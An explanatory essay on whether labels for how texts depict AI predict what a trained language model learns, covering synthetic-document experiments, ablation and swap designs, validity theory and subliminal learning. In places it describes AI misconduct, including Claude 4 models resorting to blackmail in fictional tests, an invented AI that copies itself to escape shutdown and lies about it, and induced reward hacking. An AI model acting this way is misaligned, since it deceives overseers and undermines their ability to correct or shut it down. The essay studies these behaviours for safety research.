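# Do labels for how AI is depicted track what changes a trained model?

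## What would make a label for AI depictions valid?

A labelling scheme for AI depictions is a set of categories, with rules for assigning them, that researchers use to sort documents by how they portray artificial intelligence. A scheme might separate stories in which a machine obeys its makers from stories in which it deceives them, news reports from novels, or enthusiasm from alarm. These schemes are useful because large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from enormous collections of text that include a lot of writing about AI, and some researchers suspect that this writing changes how the finished models behave. If they are right, a developer would need categories that identify which documents to remove and which to add. The categories that readers find natural may not identify those documents.

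### How developers train a language model

A language model takes text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). In the first stage of training, called pretraining, developers run the model over trillions of tokens of web pages, code and scientific writing. After each batch, an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to make the tokens that actually came next more probable. The K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence trained its largest model on 15.1 trillion tokens this way (*K2-Horizon*, 2026).

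Midtraining follows pretraining. The model still learns to predict the next token, but on a smaller and more carefully selected body of text. The K2 Team used about 1.9 trillion tokens, with more long documents, reasoning and code. The term has no standard definition. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) applies it to any phase between pretraining and post-training, but the boundary with post-training is unclear, since the K2 Team's midtraining text already included chat-format transcripts of AI agents at work. A model that has gone through only these two stages is a base model. It continues text, so it may follow a question with an answer or with more questions, as on an exam paper.

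Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Developers train it on example conversations, then often on pairs of replies with the better one marked. They also use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a checker scores the results, and training then makes successful behaviour more likely.

Most writing about AI enters in the earlier stages of training, among ordinary documents. A robot novel in the pretraining text describes how some other machine behaved and doesn't reward the model for anything, so a claim that it affects the model's own conduct needs an argument.

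### Dispositions

Depictions of AI might change a model's disposition, which is its tendency to act in a certain way across situations. Some of the literature calls this a propensity, and researchers estimate it from the model's behaviour on tests. A disposition differs from a capability. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) gives the example of a system with excellent communication skills but little tendency to manipulate, which may fail at a persuasion task for reasons unrelated to skill.

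Asking a model about itself is a poor way to find out how it will act, because the traits it reports on a questionnaire need not carry over into its actions. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) therefore gives 25 models 2,300 short scenarios and has each model say freely what it would do. Most tests in this field also use scenarios, and they usually report a misalignment rate, the share of questions on which the model chooses the action that the test's designers class as misaligned. "Misaligned" here means, roughly, contrary to what the system's developers and users intend, such as deceiving them or resisting shutdown. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) uses a more elaborate method. Annotators give each test item a lower and an upper bound on a scale, such as risk aversion, and a model's tendency suits the task if it falls between them. A statistical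 model then finds the position on the scale that best explains the tested model's successes and failures.

One test of how stable these tendencies are, in *EigenBench* (2025), crossed five models with five opening prompts, four of which set a persona such as "utilitarian" or "corporate". The prompt accounted for 79% of the variance in the scores and the underlying model for 21%. Something in the model therefore persists across prompts, but a single sentence of instruction can easily outweigh it, so a claim that a training document shifted a disposition needs tests under more than one prompt.

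### The self-fulfilling misalignment hypothesis

In a March 2025 essay, *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI*, Google DeepMind researcher Alexander Turner gave the main reason for expecting depictions to matter. He claimed that a powerful model becomes more likely to adopt bad goals when developers train it to predict text such as a blog post arguing that powerful models will probably have bad goals.

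The proposed mechanism is role-play. A base model can continue text in almost anyone's voice, and when a prompt presents the speaker as an AI assistant, the model has to draw on what it has learned about how AI assistants act. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) use the term "alignment prior" for how likely a base model is to behave well or badly once a prompt gives it a character to play. If most of the AIs in its training data scheme, scheming becomes a likely continuation. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic offer an explanation of this kind for why the company's Claude 4 models sometimes resorted to blackmail in fictional test scenarios. They think post-training had not covered such situations, so the model fell back on expectations from pretraining, most likely ones from science fiction.

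There was some evidence from the start. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues trained models on documents that discussed Claude's supposed tendency to game its scoring but never demonstrated it. They found that such documents could increase or decrease the behaviour, but presented the work as preliminary. Turner still called the effect "pretty hypothetical" in Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects pretraining to influence a model's alignment much less than post-training does. One reader of Turner's essay objected that a sufficiently capable AI would work out deception for itself, whatever its developers had removed. Turner replied that this misses the point. That seems right as far as it goes, because the hypothesis concerns what a model tends to do,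 and a model can know what deception is without tending towards it. The reader also doubted that an early tendency would matter much after many rounds of further training, and that doubt is harder to dismiss.

Natural text makes this hard to test, because gloomy stories about AI differ from cheerful news about AI in many ways at once. Many researchers therefore use synthetic document finetuning, which further trains a model on machine-written documents that resemble ordinary text and convey chosen content. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, describe the procedure in detail, using false facts such as "bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F". They first write a description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which the claim is true. A language model then proposes types of document (textbooks, news articles, academic papers), proposes specific documents of each type,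 writes them, and revises them once. The researchers mix 40,000 of these documents, at about 500 tokens each, with 40,000 ordinary web pages, and train the model to predict all of the text, as in pretraining. Afterwards they check whether the model uses the false fact unprompted, for instance when it writes software for a smart oven. To study depictions of AI, researchers can replace the false fact with a claim or a story about how AIs behave.

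### One document, four labels

An invented example shows what a reader has to do to apply a labelling scheme. In a short story, a hospital uses an AI system called Marrow to run its staff rota. Marrow finds out that the administrators plan to switch it off on Friday. On Thursday night it copies itself to a laboratory server and reports that the backup went normally. A nurse discovers the copy and shuts it down, disgusted at having trusted Marrow for so long.

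| Dimension | What the annotator decides | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour shown | Does the AI act as its operators intend? | Misaligned |
| Genre | Is this fiction, reporting, research or opinion? | Fiction |
| Endorsement | Does the text approve of the behaviour or warn against it? | Warning |
| Kind of AI | Is this a real product, a hypothetical future system or an invented character? | Invented character |

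Marrow might instead copy itself because, with the rota down, nobody would page the on-call surgeon over the weekend. Changing this one detail doesn't change the genre, but some annotators will now call the behaviour aligned because it protects patients, while others will still call it misaligned because Marrow lied to the people in charge. If the nurse hesitates, the endorsement label also becomes less reliable.

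### Agreement, meaning and effect

Whether annotators agree is a question of reliability. Raw agreement flatters a scheme when one label is rare, so researchers commonly correct for chance with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed rate of agreement and p_e is the rate expected from guessing. Suppose two annotators each mark 10% of documents as misaligned and agree on 91% of the whole set. If they had guessed at those rates, they would have agreed on 0.1² + 0.9² = 82% of documents. Kappa is therefore 0.09/0.18 = 0.5, a much weaker result than 91% agreement.

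People can agree on a label and still be wrong about what it measures. Construct validity is the degree to which a label measures the property it is named after. The idea comes from psychological testing, and its classic treatment is Cronbach and Meehl's *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955). They imagine a test whose scores correlate at .50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear they have failed an exam. Using the scores to predict sweating requires no interpretation, but claiming that the test measures proneness to anxiety does, because it might instead measure academic ambition. Researchers can decide between the two interpretations by collecting further results that each predicts differently. If the scores also correlate with friends' ratings of tenseness and barely correlate with vocational aims, ambition looks unlikely. Cronbach and Meehl call the system of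 lawlike relations around a construct a nomological network, and they insist that validation is a matter of degree and never certifies a test once and for all.

The endorsement label can be tested the same way. Annotators, or the language model standing in for them, may be responding to tone and marking a text as a warning whenever its vocabulary is grim. To check, one could rewrite the Marrow story in breezy prose with the nurse's verdict intact, write a second version in grim prose that takes the machine's side, and see whether the label follows the tone or the story's judgment of the machine. Two laboratories that disagree about the surgeon version of Marrow are defining "misaligned" differently. Cronbach and Meehl describe the same problem with "aggressiveness". If one psychologist uses the word for overt assault and another includes repressed hostility, the same evidence will convince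 the second that a test measures aggressiveness and convince the first that it doesn't.

Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The Concept of Validity*, found the network too indirect and proposed something simpler. A test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and if variations in it cause variations in the test's results. Because this definition is causal, it is tempting to think that a training experiment could check it. It can't, since the arrow points somewhere else:

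- Measurement: a property of the text → the label an annotator assigns.
- Training: documents with that property → changed weights → a disposition → a score on a behavioural test.

Borsboom and colleagues' condition concerns the first line. Causal relevance, the property that matters to a developer, concerns the second: a category has it, for a given disposition, if changing how much of the category a model trains on changes that disposition. The label itself has no place in the second line, because the model trains on the documents and never sees what the annotators wrote about them. A label can therefore pass either test and fail the other. (Their condition does return at the far end of the second line, where the score is supposed to measure the disposition. A model that simply favours the first option would get a misalignment rate too, which is why Tice and colleagues ran every question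 with the answers in both orders.)

An experiment by Slocum and colleagues shows how an accurate label can fail to track what a model learns. Earlier work had suggested that models learn to trust reliable-looking sources, so the researchers wrote three versions of their synthetic documents. One attributed the false claims to well-known real people and institutions, another to believable invented ones, and the third to nobody. Annotators would rarely disagree about whether a text cites a real institution, and the label would describe the text accurately. Yet the model learned the false facts equally well from all three versions. Those facts were about cakes and concrete, not AI, and a different outcome measure might have shown a difference.

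The opposite case is a keyword list. Tice and colleagues, who pretrained models of 6.9 billion parameters, removed text about AI with a two-stage blocklist. One stage covered AI talk in general, and the other covered negative mentions of intelligent machines and other non-human minds, such as HAL 9000. The blocklist flagged 9.3% of the pretraining data. It is a very poor measure of "text that portrays AI as misaligned" because it also flags harmless discussion. But the model trained without the flagged text chose the misaligned action on 31% of the main test questions, compared with 45% for the model that kept it. Something in the flagged text therefore affects the model's choices, but the blocklist is too crude to identify what.

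### What the labels are for

One could conclude that only training effects matter. Cronbach and Meehl describe an employer who doesn't care whether a worker can manipulate blocks, as long as the score on the block test predicts something the employer does care about. A developer deciding what to filter is in a similar position. Annotation costs money, and for this purpose that money is wasted on a category that has no effect on the model, however reliably annotators can apply it.

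This view is reasonable for someone with one model and one filter, but it gets weaker when the situation changes. Cronbach and Meehl pointed out that people who use tests in practice have to predict behaviour in new circumstances, where nobody has yet measured a correlation, and that they need constructs of some generality to do so. A blocklist that worked on last year's English web pages offers little guidance about Japanese comics, or about next year's novels with new names for their machines. The view also risks being circular. If "harmful depiction" just means whatever text raises the misalignment rate, then harmful depictions raise that rate by definition.

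Other people want labels to describe culture. A media historian may ask whether films about AI grew darker after chatbots became common, or whether newspapers are gloomier than novelists. Reliability and construct validity are essential for answering these questions, but the effect on a language model is irrelevant. Confusing the two purposes can do some harm, as in the discussion under Turner's essay. A reader asked for a disclaimer, expecting some people to use the idea as a "cheap rhetorical cudgel" against anyone who warns about AI. Turner first resisted, then added a note saying that the place to intervene is AI training, not human conversation. A safety researcher's warning may well belong in a category that developers choose to filter, but that doesn't mean it wasn't worth writing.

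The descriptive view doesn't support advice about training data. Anyone who goes from "most fiction about AI is hostile" to "developers should remove hostile fiction" is making a causal claim and needs causal evidence for it. The descriptive view does support recording more distinctions than the training evidence can yet justify, because an experimenter can merge two categories that turn out to have the same effect, but can't separate them later unless somebody wrote down the difference.

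## How can a training run test a category?

To test whether a category causally affects a disposition, researchers have to train at least two models on text that differs in the category and in as little else as possible. This is hard because text removed from a corpus of fixed size has to be replaced with other text, and rewriting a document to change how it depicts AI may change other things about it too.

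### Four comparisons

Suppose a labelling scheme sorts a corpus into K categories, and write w for the list of their shares, w₁ to w_K, which add up to 1. A training procedure T turns the corpus into a model. It covers everything except the text itself, such as the size of the model, the number of tokens, the learning rate and any post-training. A disposition score D, such as the misalignment rate, comes from testing the finished model. Two runs on the same corpus with different training seeds will give slightly different scores, so what matters is the average:

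M(w) = average of D(T(w)) over training seeds

An ablation run leaves out a category k and fills the gap with some replacement text r:

ablation effect = M(w) − M(w with r in place of k)

The blocklist experiment by Tice and colleagues has this form, with the flagged text as k. Ablation suits a developer who wants to know what a filter would do, because it removes documents that are actually in the corpus. But a filter removes knowledge along with depictions. Tice and colleagues' filtered model chose fewer misaligned actions than the unfiltered one on the main test, yet it scored higher on dark traits such as Machiavellianism on a personality questionnaire. They suspect that the filtered model had a poor understanding of how an AI system should behave and so answered the questionnaire closer to chance.

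Upsampling adds text from the category until it makes up an extra share d of the corpus, which is the dose. Everything else shrinks in proportion:

upsampling effect = M((1 − d)·w + d·k) − M(w)

Adding documents from a category need not have the opposite effect of removing them. If a corpus already contains many stories about treacherous machines, adding another 1% may change nothing, even though removing them all would change the model. Removing a category can also do nothing because other categories teach the model the same thing, even if adding a lot of it has an effect. A null result from only one of these tests therefore doesn't show that a category has no effect.

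A swap compares two matched corpora, a and b, which differ in one property while topic, genre and length stay the same:

swap effect = M((1 − d)·w + d·a) − M((1 − d)·w + d·b)

A training run can test a category by comparing two models trained on the same amount of extra text about the same subjects, with only the category changed. Any effect of simply training on more text about AI then cancels out. Two of Tice and colleagues' models can be compared this way. For each of 2,671 test questions, language models wrote an average of about 2,800 documents in which an AI in a similar situation takes the aligned action, and about as many in which it takes the misaligned one. *Social Priors* (Kumar, Eilender and Anderson, 2026) used four matched corpora that differ only in the motive they attribute to people who use AI.

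A scheme can do well in all these comparisons and still draw its lines in the wrong places. "Fiction about AI" might show a large ablation effect because of one half of it, say the stories that a machine narrates, while the other half does nothing. The split test looks for this. It divides category k into k₁ and k₂ and trains on each half at equal tokens:

split difference = M((1 − d)·w + d·k₁) − M((1 − d)·w + d·k₂)

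A split uses the same formula as a swap, but an annotator sorts existing documents instead of somebody writing new ones in pairs for the test. The halves may therefore also differ in length, topic or age.

A distinction is irrelevant to D if the split difference stays within a stated margin m across doses and settings. The margin allows for variation between runs and for differences too small to matter in practice, since a developer wouldn't redesign a filter over half a point. The experimenter should state m before training, because experimenters who set it afterward tend to make it wide enough to cover the result. The whole range of plausible values must lie within the margin, so a single noisy estimate of zero isn't enough. "Settings" covers other base models, training procedures, test prompts and surrounding text. The result applies only to D, so a distinction that makes no difference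 to deception might still matter for flattery.

One precaution that takes little compute is to also split the category at random and train a model on each half. Any difference between those two models is due to chance.

### The text that goes in instead

Nutrition researchers have the same problem with diets. Someone who eats less red meat but the same number of calories eats more of something else, and the effect on health depends on whether that is lentils or doughnuts. *Food Substitution Modeling Approaches* distinguishes "specified" substitutions, which name the replacement food, from "nonspecified" ones, which exchange a food for the rest of the diet in general.

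A little algebra shows why the replacement is part of the treatment. Suppose that for small changes each category j moves the misalignment rate by b_j points for every percentage point of the corpus it occupies. Moving d percentage points of the corpus from r to k then changes the rate by

d · (b_k − b_r)

If every b were larger by the same amount, this difference would be unchanged, so no experiment on a corpus of fixed size can isolate b_k. The effect of misaligned AI stories is well defined only relative to the text that replaces them. With invented values of +3 for misaligned AI stories, 0 for recipes and −5 for aligned AI stories, removing 1% of misaligned stories lowers the misalignment rate by 3 points if recipes replace them and by 8 if aligned stories do. Two laboratories could therefore remove the same stories and get different but correct results because they chose different replacements.

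Mixed replacements cause further problems. In simulations, *Theory and performance of substitution models for estimating relative causal effects* found that two standard statistical methods worked well when one food replaced another, but gave biased estimates when several foods replaced it. A training experiment avoids that bias because the experimenter chooses the replacement instead of inferring it from people's diets, but the result still holds only for that replacement.

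Tice and colleagues replaced the text they filtered out by resampling documents that had passed the filter, so the filtered model trained on 500 billion tokens, of which 453.5 billion were unique. This nonspecified substitution seems sensible, since a developer who filters will usually have to reuse what is left. But the comparison then combines three changes: less text about misaligned machines, less text about AI of any kind, and about 46 billion repeated tokens. A run that dropped a random 9.3% of documents and refilled the gap in the same way would isolate the effect of the repeats. Replacing the flagged documents with neutral writing about AI would show how much of the 14-point drop in the misalignment rate depends on how the text depicts AI behaving.

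Total tokens also have to be equal, because a model that trains on more text goes through more updates and usually becomes more capable. A more capable model may score differently on a test of dispositions because it understands the questions better. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) let the total vary instead. They trained models of about a billion parameters on clean web text mixed with posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse. They kept the amount of clean text constant and raised the toxic share from 0 to 25%, which increased the total from 20.1 to 25.7 billion tokens. They did this because, if toxic posts had displaced clean text, any harm might have come from the missing clean text.

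Adding text to a fixed corpus keeps the background text the same but makes training longer. In Li and colleagues' experiment, the model with the most toxic text had 28% more training than the model with none. They report that a moderate amount of toxic text improved general capability, and extra training could account for part of that. A separate run with another 5.6 billion tokens of clean text would have settled the question. Tice and colleagues also added their synthetic documents to the ordinary corpus, but 5 billion tokens on top of 500 billion makes training only 1% longer, which is unlikely to matter much. The swap and the split avoid this problem because both models in the comparison have the same background text and the same total amount of text.

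Researchers also need to choose between documents and tokens as the unit of measurement. *Food substitutions revisited* notes that the methods recover the true effect of a substitution only if researchers use one unit throughout. The synthetic articles that Tice and colleagues used average roughly 740 tokens, while one of their fiction collections, made up of 5,219 public-domain stories rewritten to include a kindly AI companion, averages about 169,000 tokens per text. At equal tokens, one rewritten story is matched with some 230 articles, each with its own AI making its own decision. Equal tokens is the better default because it fixes the amount of training, but a "fiction" arm that looks weak on that basis may just contain fewer depictions.

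### Two labels at once

So far each comparison has tested one label. An invented example shows what that can miss. Imagine four models that share a background corpus and a training procedure. Each also trains on the same dose of one extra kind of document, and afterwards the misalignment rates (in per cent) are as follows:

| Extra documents | Aligned AI | Misaligned AI | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
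| Non-fiction | 10 | 50 | 30 |
| Fiction | 30 | 36 | 33 |

The effect of the AI's behaviour depends on genre, at 40 points in non-fiction and 6 in fiction. The averages hide this. Genre shifts the average rate by only 3 points, so an experimenter with a margin of 5 would drop the label to save on annotation. The difference could arise if a model generalised to its own conduct from reports but mostly not from novels.

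Without the genre label, the experimenter would record only the average effect of behaviour, 23 points, which is wrong for both genres. A developer who relied on that figure and removed misaligned machines from novels would gain 6 points instead of 23. So a label can seem irrelevant on its own but still determine whether another label matters.

The 3-point average is also less solid than it looks. Among documents with aligned AIs, fiction gives a rate 20 points higher than non-fiction, and among documents with misaligned AIs it gives a rate 14 points lower. The average depends on how much weight each kind of document gets. The 2018 draft of *How to Make Causal Inferences Using Texts*, by the political scientist Naoki Egami and colleagues, states this in general form. The average effect of one component of a text is its effect at each setting of the other components, weighted by a distribution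 that the analyst chooses. If p is the weight on aligned documents, then here

average effect of genre = 20p − 14(1 − p)

This is 3 points at p = 0.5, −7 at p = 0.2, and zero at about p = 0.41. Two teams could therefore disagree about whether fiction is good or bad for models only because they disagree about what share of the world's AI stories end well. So a label can be called irrelevant only if it has no effect across settings, including each value of the other labels. Comparing genres within only the aligned documents, or only the misaligned ones, would have shown the difference.

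(The averages in the table come from separate models. A single model that trained on a half-and-half mixture might land somewhere else, since documents in the same corpus can reinforce or counteract each other.)

Real results show a milder version of the same pattern. In Tice and colleagues' base models, removing the flagged AI text lowered the 45% misalignment rate by 14 points. In models that also trained on synthetic documents about aligned AIs, the same removal lowered the rate by only 5 points, from 9.2% to 4.2%. Filtering therefore looks less important alongside good examples when measured in points, but more important in proportional terms, since it removed 54% of the misaligned choices in those models and 31% in the first pair. When rates are close to zero, whether two factors interact depends on the scale, so an experimenter has to say which scale matters and why. A company counting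 incidents probably cares about points. In the invented example, behaviour matters more in non-fiction on either scale, because misaligned documents multiply the rate by 5 in non-fiction and by 1.2 in fiction.

Researchers will have to choose which pairs of labels to cross, because training a model for every combination would take too much compute. A scheme with two kinds of behaviour, four genres, two stances and three kinds of AI has 48 combinations. One of Tice and colleagues' full pretraining runs took around 20,000 hours on Nvidia's H100 chips, so training one model per combination would take nearly a million hours, with no repeats to average out chance. Behaviour and genre seem a good first pair to cross, because there is a plausible reason to expect them to interact.

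### When a label stands in for something else

Political scientists faced this problem earlier with human readers. They want to know how a particular feature of a text affects people, for instance whether mentioning military service makes a candidate more popular, but they can only show people whole texts. In *How to make causal inferences using texts*, Egami, Fong and colleagues (2022) call the rule that turns a text into a label a codebook function, g. A scheme for labelling AI depictions is a codebook function, so their theory about g applies to it.

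The main result comes from Fong and Grimmer (2023), in *Causal Inference with Latent Treatments*. Let Z = g(text) be the label, 1 or 0, and let B stand for every other feature of the text that affects readers. The analyst doesn't know B. The effect of the label is then

effect of Z = Σ_b [Y(1, b) − Y(0, b)] · Pr(B = b)

where Y(z, b) is the average response to texts with label z and other features b. Fong and Grimmer show that assigning texts to readers at random is not enough to recover this number from a simple comparison of averages. One of two further things must also hold: the label is statistically independent of the other features, or the other features don't affect the outcome.

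They illustrate this with invented figures for campaign advertisements, half of which also discuss policy. Negativity lowers turnout by 5 points in one of these two kinds of advertisement and by 11 in the other, so the true average effect is −8. But three quarters of the negative advertisements are of the kind with the 5-point effect, compared with one third of the others. Simply comparing turnout between negative and other advertisements gives −10.7, even though every voter received an advertisement at random.

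The same arithmetic applies to the fiction example. Suppose that in natural text 80% of AI fiction shows misaligned machines, compared with 30% of non-fiction, and that the rates in the table average in those proportions. Documents labelled "fiction" would then give a misalignment rate of 34.8%, and the rest 22%. The 13-point gap would look like an effect of genre, but it falls to 3 points when behaviour is balanced across genres. A split test on natural documents is open to this error even if the experimenter equalises token counts.

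Fong and Grimmer call it aliasing when another feature changes along with the label. They reviewed 51 articles that used texts as treatments, all from two leading political science journals. In two thirds of the 29 survey experiments, another feature might have aliased the treatment, and all but one of those experiments used a single text per condition. One of their examples compares an ethnic appeal to vote with a message about recycling, and only the appeal mentions an election.

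Writing documents to order reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) tested whether documents in favour of animal welfare work better when they link compassion to AI. They trained two copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, on 5,400 documents each, and the AI-linked documents made the model noticeably more compassionate. But the prompt template for the AI-linked set also states that AI systems develop empathy "for non-human entities", while the other template refers only to "welfare considerations" and leaves the rest of the pipeline to make clear that this means animals. Brazilek and Tidmarsh acknowledge the difference and observe that their generated tests consistently discuss non-human welfare. Even so, part of the gain could come from the explicit mention of non-human entities.

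For survey experiments, Fong and Grimmer recommend writing many versions of each text. In an experiment on American support for protesters in Hong Kong, they described a past US commitment to the territory in 100 ways. These passages often mentioned dates from decades ago, which could have accounted for the effect on support. Because the versions varied, Fong and Grimmer could adjust for the dates afterwards, and the effect fell only from 5.2 to 4.7 points on a 100-point scale. In their other application, readers rated Donald Trump's tweets. Among Democrats, tweets attacking the media or Hillary Clinton scored about 45 points lower on a scale from −200 to 200, and 34 points lower after an adjustment for positive sentiment. About a quarter of the topic's apparent effect was due to tone, or at least could not be separated from it statistically.

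Whether to adjust for tone depends on what the experiment is for. Fong and Grimmer also warn against adjusting for features that are consequences of the treatment, such as the tone of a negative advertisement. Similarly, stories in which a machine betrays its makers tend to be grim because of the betrayal. A developer deciding whether to filter out such stories should not adjust for tone, because the filter will remove the grim tone too. A researcher who wants to know whether models learn from the machine's conduct should hold tone fixed, because grimness could also explain the result. Both experiments are legitimate, but they estimate different effects, so a paper that reports "the effect of misaligned depictions" should specify which one it means.

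The theory needs some modification before it applies to language models. In a survey, each of two thousand people reads one text and gives one answer, so the analyst can adjust for features noticed later. A model is trained on every document in its corpus and ends up with one score, so the experiment has only as many data points as runs, even if each run includes forty thousand varied documents. Two runs are too few for later adjustment, so the experimenter has to account for rival features beforehand, through matching or extra arms.

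A label can also be too coarse. The approach assumes that two texts with the same label have the same effect, on average, once their other features are balanced. The 2018 draft by Egami and colleagues gives the example of two biographies that both mention military service, one of which adds that the candidate received a dishonourable discharge. Such cases are easy to find in depictions of AI. The original Marrow story and the surgeon version may both be labelled "misaligned". If they affect a model differently, the measured effect of the label depends on how many stories of each kind the corpus contains.

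Egami and colleagues note that researchers rarely know the right codebook in advance, so they read some documents, draft categories and revise them. If they revise while looking at the results, they can always find some division of the texts that seems to matter, and they can easily justify it afterwards. Egami and colleagues recommend developing the codebook on one part of the data, then leaving it unchanged and estimating effects once on the rest. Similarly, if a team notices in its first training runs that "stories with a named AI" seem to cause the harm, it needs new documents and new runs to test that hypothesis.

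They also doubt that effect sizes carry over from one setting to another. Measuring right-wing populism requires different codebooks for American and British editorials, so they recommend checking whether an effect has the same direction in both places, not the same size. Anyone who tests "misaligned AI" in English web text and then in Japanese comics should probably expect, at most, effects in the same direction.

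### The model that wrote the documents

In most of this research, a language model writes the training documents, but few annotators would think to record which one. Brazilek and Tidmarsh tested whether the choice of writer matters by giving the same templates to three models, training Llama on each set of documents, and scoring the results on a 26-question test of reasoning about animal welfare. Llama scored 46.7% after training on documents by Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, 38.4% after training on those by Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, and 37.3% after training on those by xAI's Grok-4-Fast. In a separate experiment, they compared documents on animal welfare with documents on urban density from a matched pipeline. Changing the topic made a difference of 11 points, compared with up to 9 for changing the writer.

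Each writer had only one training run, so some of the gap may be due to chance. The small p-values that Brazilek and Tidmarsh report come from repeatedly testing the same trained models, so they cannot rule out chance. If the gap is real, the most likely causes are ordinary ones, such as how vividly each writer describes an animal's interests or how closely it follows the template. A careful reader could detect those differences, but other research has found influences that a reader often cannot detect.

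*Subliminal Learning* (Cloud and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which a "teacher" model receives an instruction such as "You love owls" and then continues lists of random-looking numbers. The researchers discard any reply that contains anything except numbers. They then train a "student", a copy of the same base model, on the remaining lists without the instruction. The student often names the owl when asked about its favourite animal. Nothing in the lists is about owls, so a labelling scheme based on content, however detailed, would give the teacher's lists and ordinary lists the same label.

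How much an experimenter should worry about subliminal learning depends on when it occurs. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) reports that the effect is most consistent when teacher and student derive from the same model, but that it can transfer between different models when the teacher's prompts cover a broad range of subjects. Feng, Springer and colleagues also found weak transfer through number lists across base models in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026).

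Feng and colleagues showed that the training method also matters a great deal. Many small experiments use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes a model's weights and trains a small add-on whose "rank" limits how many directions the change can take. In their experiments, this restriction strengthened odd side effects, although one would expect it to suppress them. After training on 25,800 lists from a cat-loving teacher model, a student model named the cat as its favourite animal 3% of the time when all its weights were free to change, and 87% of the time when only a rank-1 add-on was trained. Penalties that keep the weights close to their starting point had a similar effect.

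The amount of distinct text mattered too. With 10,000 lists, only the lowest-rank students picked up the preference, but with 500,000 every student did, including the one whose weights were all trained. At higher ranks, repeating the 10,000 lists up to forty times did not make up for the smaller number of distinct lists. *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) also found stronger transfer with more teacher-written data in models that handle images, and that some of the teacher's wording habits passed to the student along with its preference.

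These results are also a reason to be cautious about declaring a factor irrelevant. Nief and colleagues (2026) compared ranks at a single learning rate and concluded that subliminal learning was an artefact of LoRA. When Feng and colleagues tuned the learning rate for each rank and added data, the effect appeared without LoRA. The choice of test question can also hide the effect. Many of their student models answered "Qwen", the name of the underlying model, when asked for a favourite animal in one word, but kept mentioning the teacher's animal in answers to everyday questions.

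Researchers still disagree about the mechanism. One proposal is that raising the probability of "owl" inside a model also raises the probability of certain unrelated tokens, which then turn up in the lists. Another is that the teacher's instruction shifts the model's internal activity in one direction, and that training on the lists reproduces the shift. In a version of the experiment called phantom transfer, the teacher answers ordinary questions and a filter is meant to remove any answer that hints at its preference. That version works across different models, but later investigation found that the filtered answers still contained faint traces of the preference, which people and language models could often spot. So some "subliminal" transfer comes from content that the filter missed.

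The traits in these studies are mostly simple ones, such as a favourite animal or a favoured religion. Feng and colleagues regard it as an open question which more complex behaviours can pass in this way, so a tendency to deceive may not transfer as easily as a fondness for cats. But the experiment closely resembles a swap between matched corpora. The owl teacher and the neutral teacher are the same model with different instructions. When an experimenter asks one model to write first about trustworthy AIs and then about treacherous ones, the two corpora also come from the same model with different instructions. Using a single writer keeps the general style constant, but it can't remove traces of the instruction itself. If those traces contributed to the swap effect, the effect would be real, but a developer could learn little from it about human-written stories with the same label.

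Selecting documents may carry a similar risk. Feng and colleagues also studied logit-linear selection, which selects from existing pairs of answers instead of generating new text. A model instructed to love owls scores each pair by how well that instruction explains the preference for one answer over the other. A student trained on the top-scoring pairs can acquire the love of owls. This task is very different from labelling web pages as fiction or non-fiction, and the evidence concerns preference pairs, not pretraining text, but it is still a reason to record which model did the labelling.

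Experimenters can address this with moderate effort. The trained model should not share a base model with the writer. Tice and colleagues met this condition by training their models from scratch on documents by six other language models. Using several writers also helps, provided each contributes the same share of every category; otherwise the writer varies with the label. It is better still to treat the writer as a second label and cross it with the first, as with genre and behaviour. If documents about misaligned AIs raise the misalignment rate by a similar amount whichever model wrote them, the writer's peculiarities are unlikely to explain the increase. A difference is weak evidence about the category if it appears with only one writer, and only in a low-rank add-on to that writer's own base model.

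## Does the split between aligned and misaligned AI predict what models learn?

Most labelling schemes first separate documents in which AI behaves well from those in which it behaves badly. Tice and colleagues tested this distinction by varying the text about AI in 500 billion tokens of pretraining and a further 50 billion tokens of midtraining. In the February 2026 revision of their paper, documents about well-behaved AIs changed the base models a great deal, while documents about badly behaved AIs changed them much less, and not at all on one set of questions.

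### The questions and the documents

The test has 4,174 questions, each describing a situation and two possible actions. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote them from published material on AI risk and marked one action in each pair as aligned and the other as misaligned. In one question, an AI designing its successor can make it loyal to the developers' official goals, or make it loyal to the AI's own values while evaluators believe otherwise. Tice and colleagues wanted the misaligned action to be tempting, so it usually gives the AI something useful for almost any goal, such as resources or protection from shutdown.

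Claude based 2,671 of the questions on blog posts, essays, podcast transcripts and *AI 2027*, a forecast of how AI might develop. It based the other 1,503 on the ten chapters of a textbook, *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society*. Only the article questions have matching training documents, so the textbook questions show whether a model applies what it learned to situations the documents don't cover. A language model wrote each document from a description of the situation, the action the AI takes and the action it doesn't take. The documents were news articles, research papers, lectures, film summaries and similar texts. The model was told to explain why the AI made this choice and would not make the other, without quoting either option. Swapping the two actions in the template produced the opposite kind of document.

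This is a fairly mild test of generalisation. The same model wrote both sets of questions in the same format, and the options follow recognisable patterns of phrasing. In the examples that Tice and colleagues print, the aligned action often includes a drawback ("even though this may delay deployment"), while the misaligned one often includes an excuse starting with "since". Many aligned actions also consist of reporting something to humans, so a model that had learned only that AIs report things would do well on both sets.

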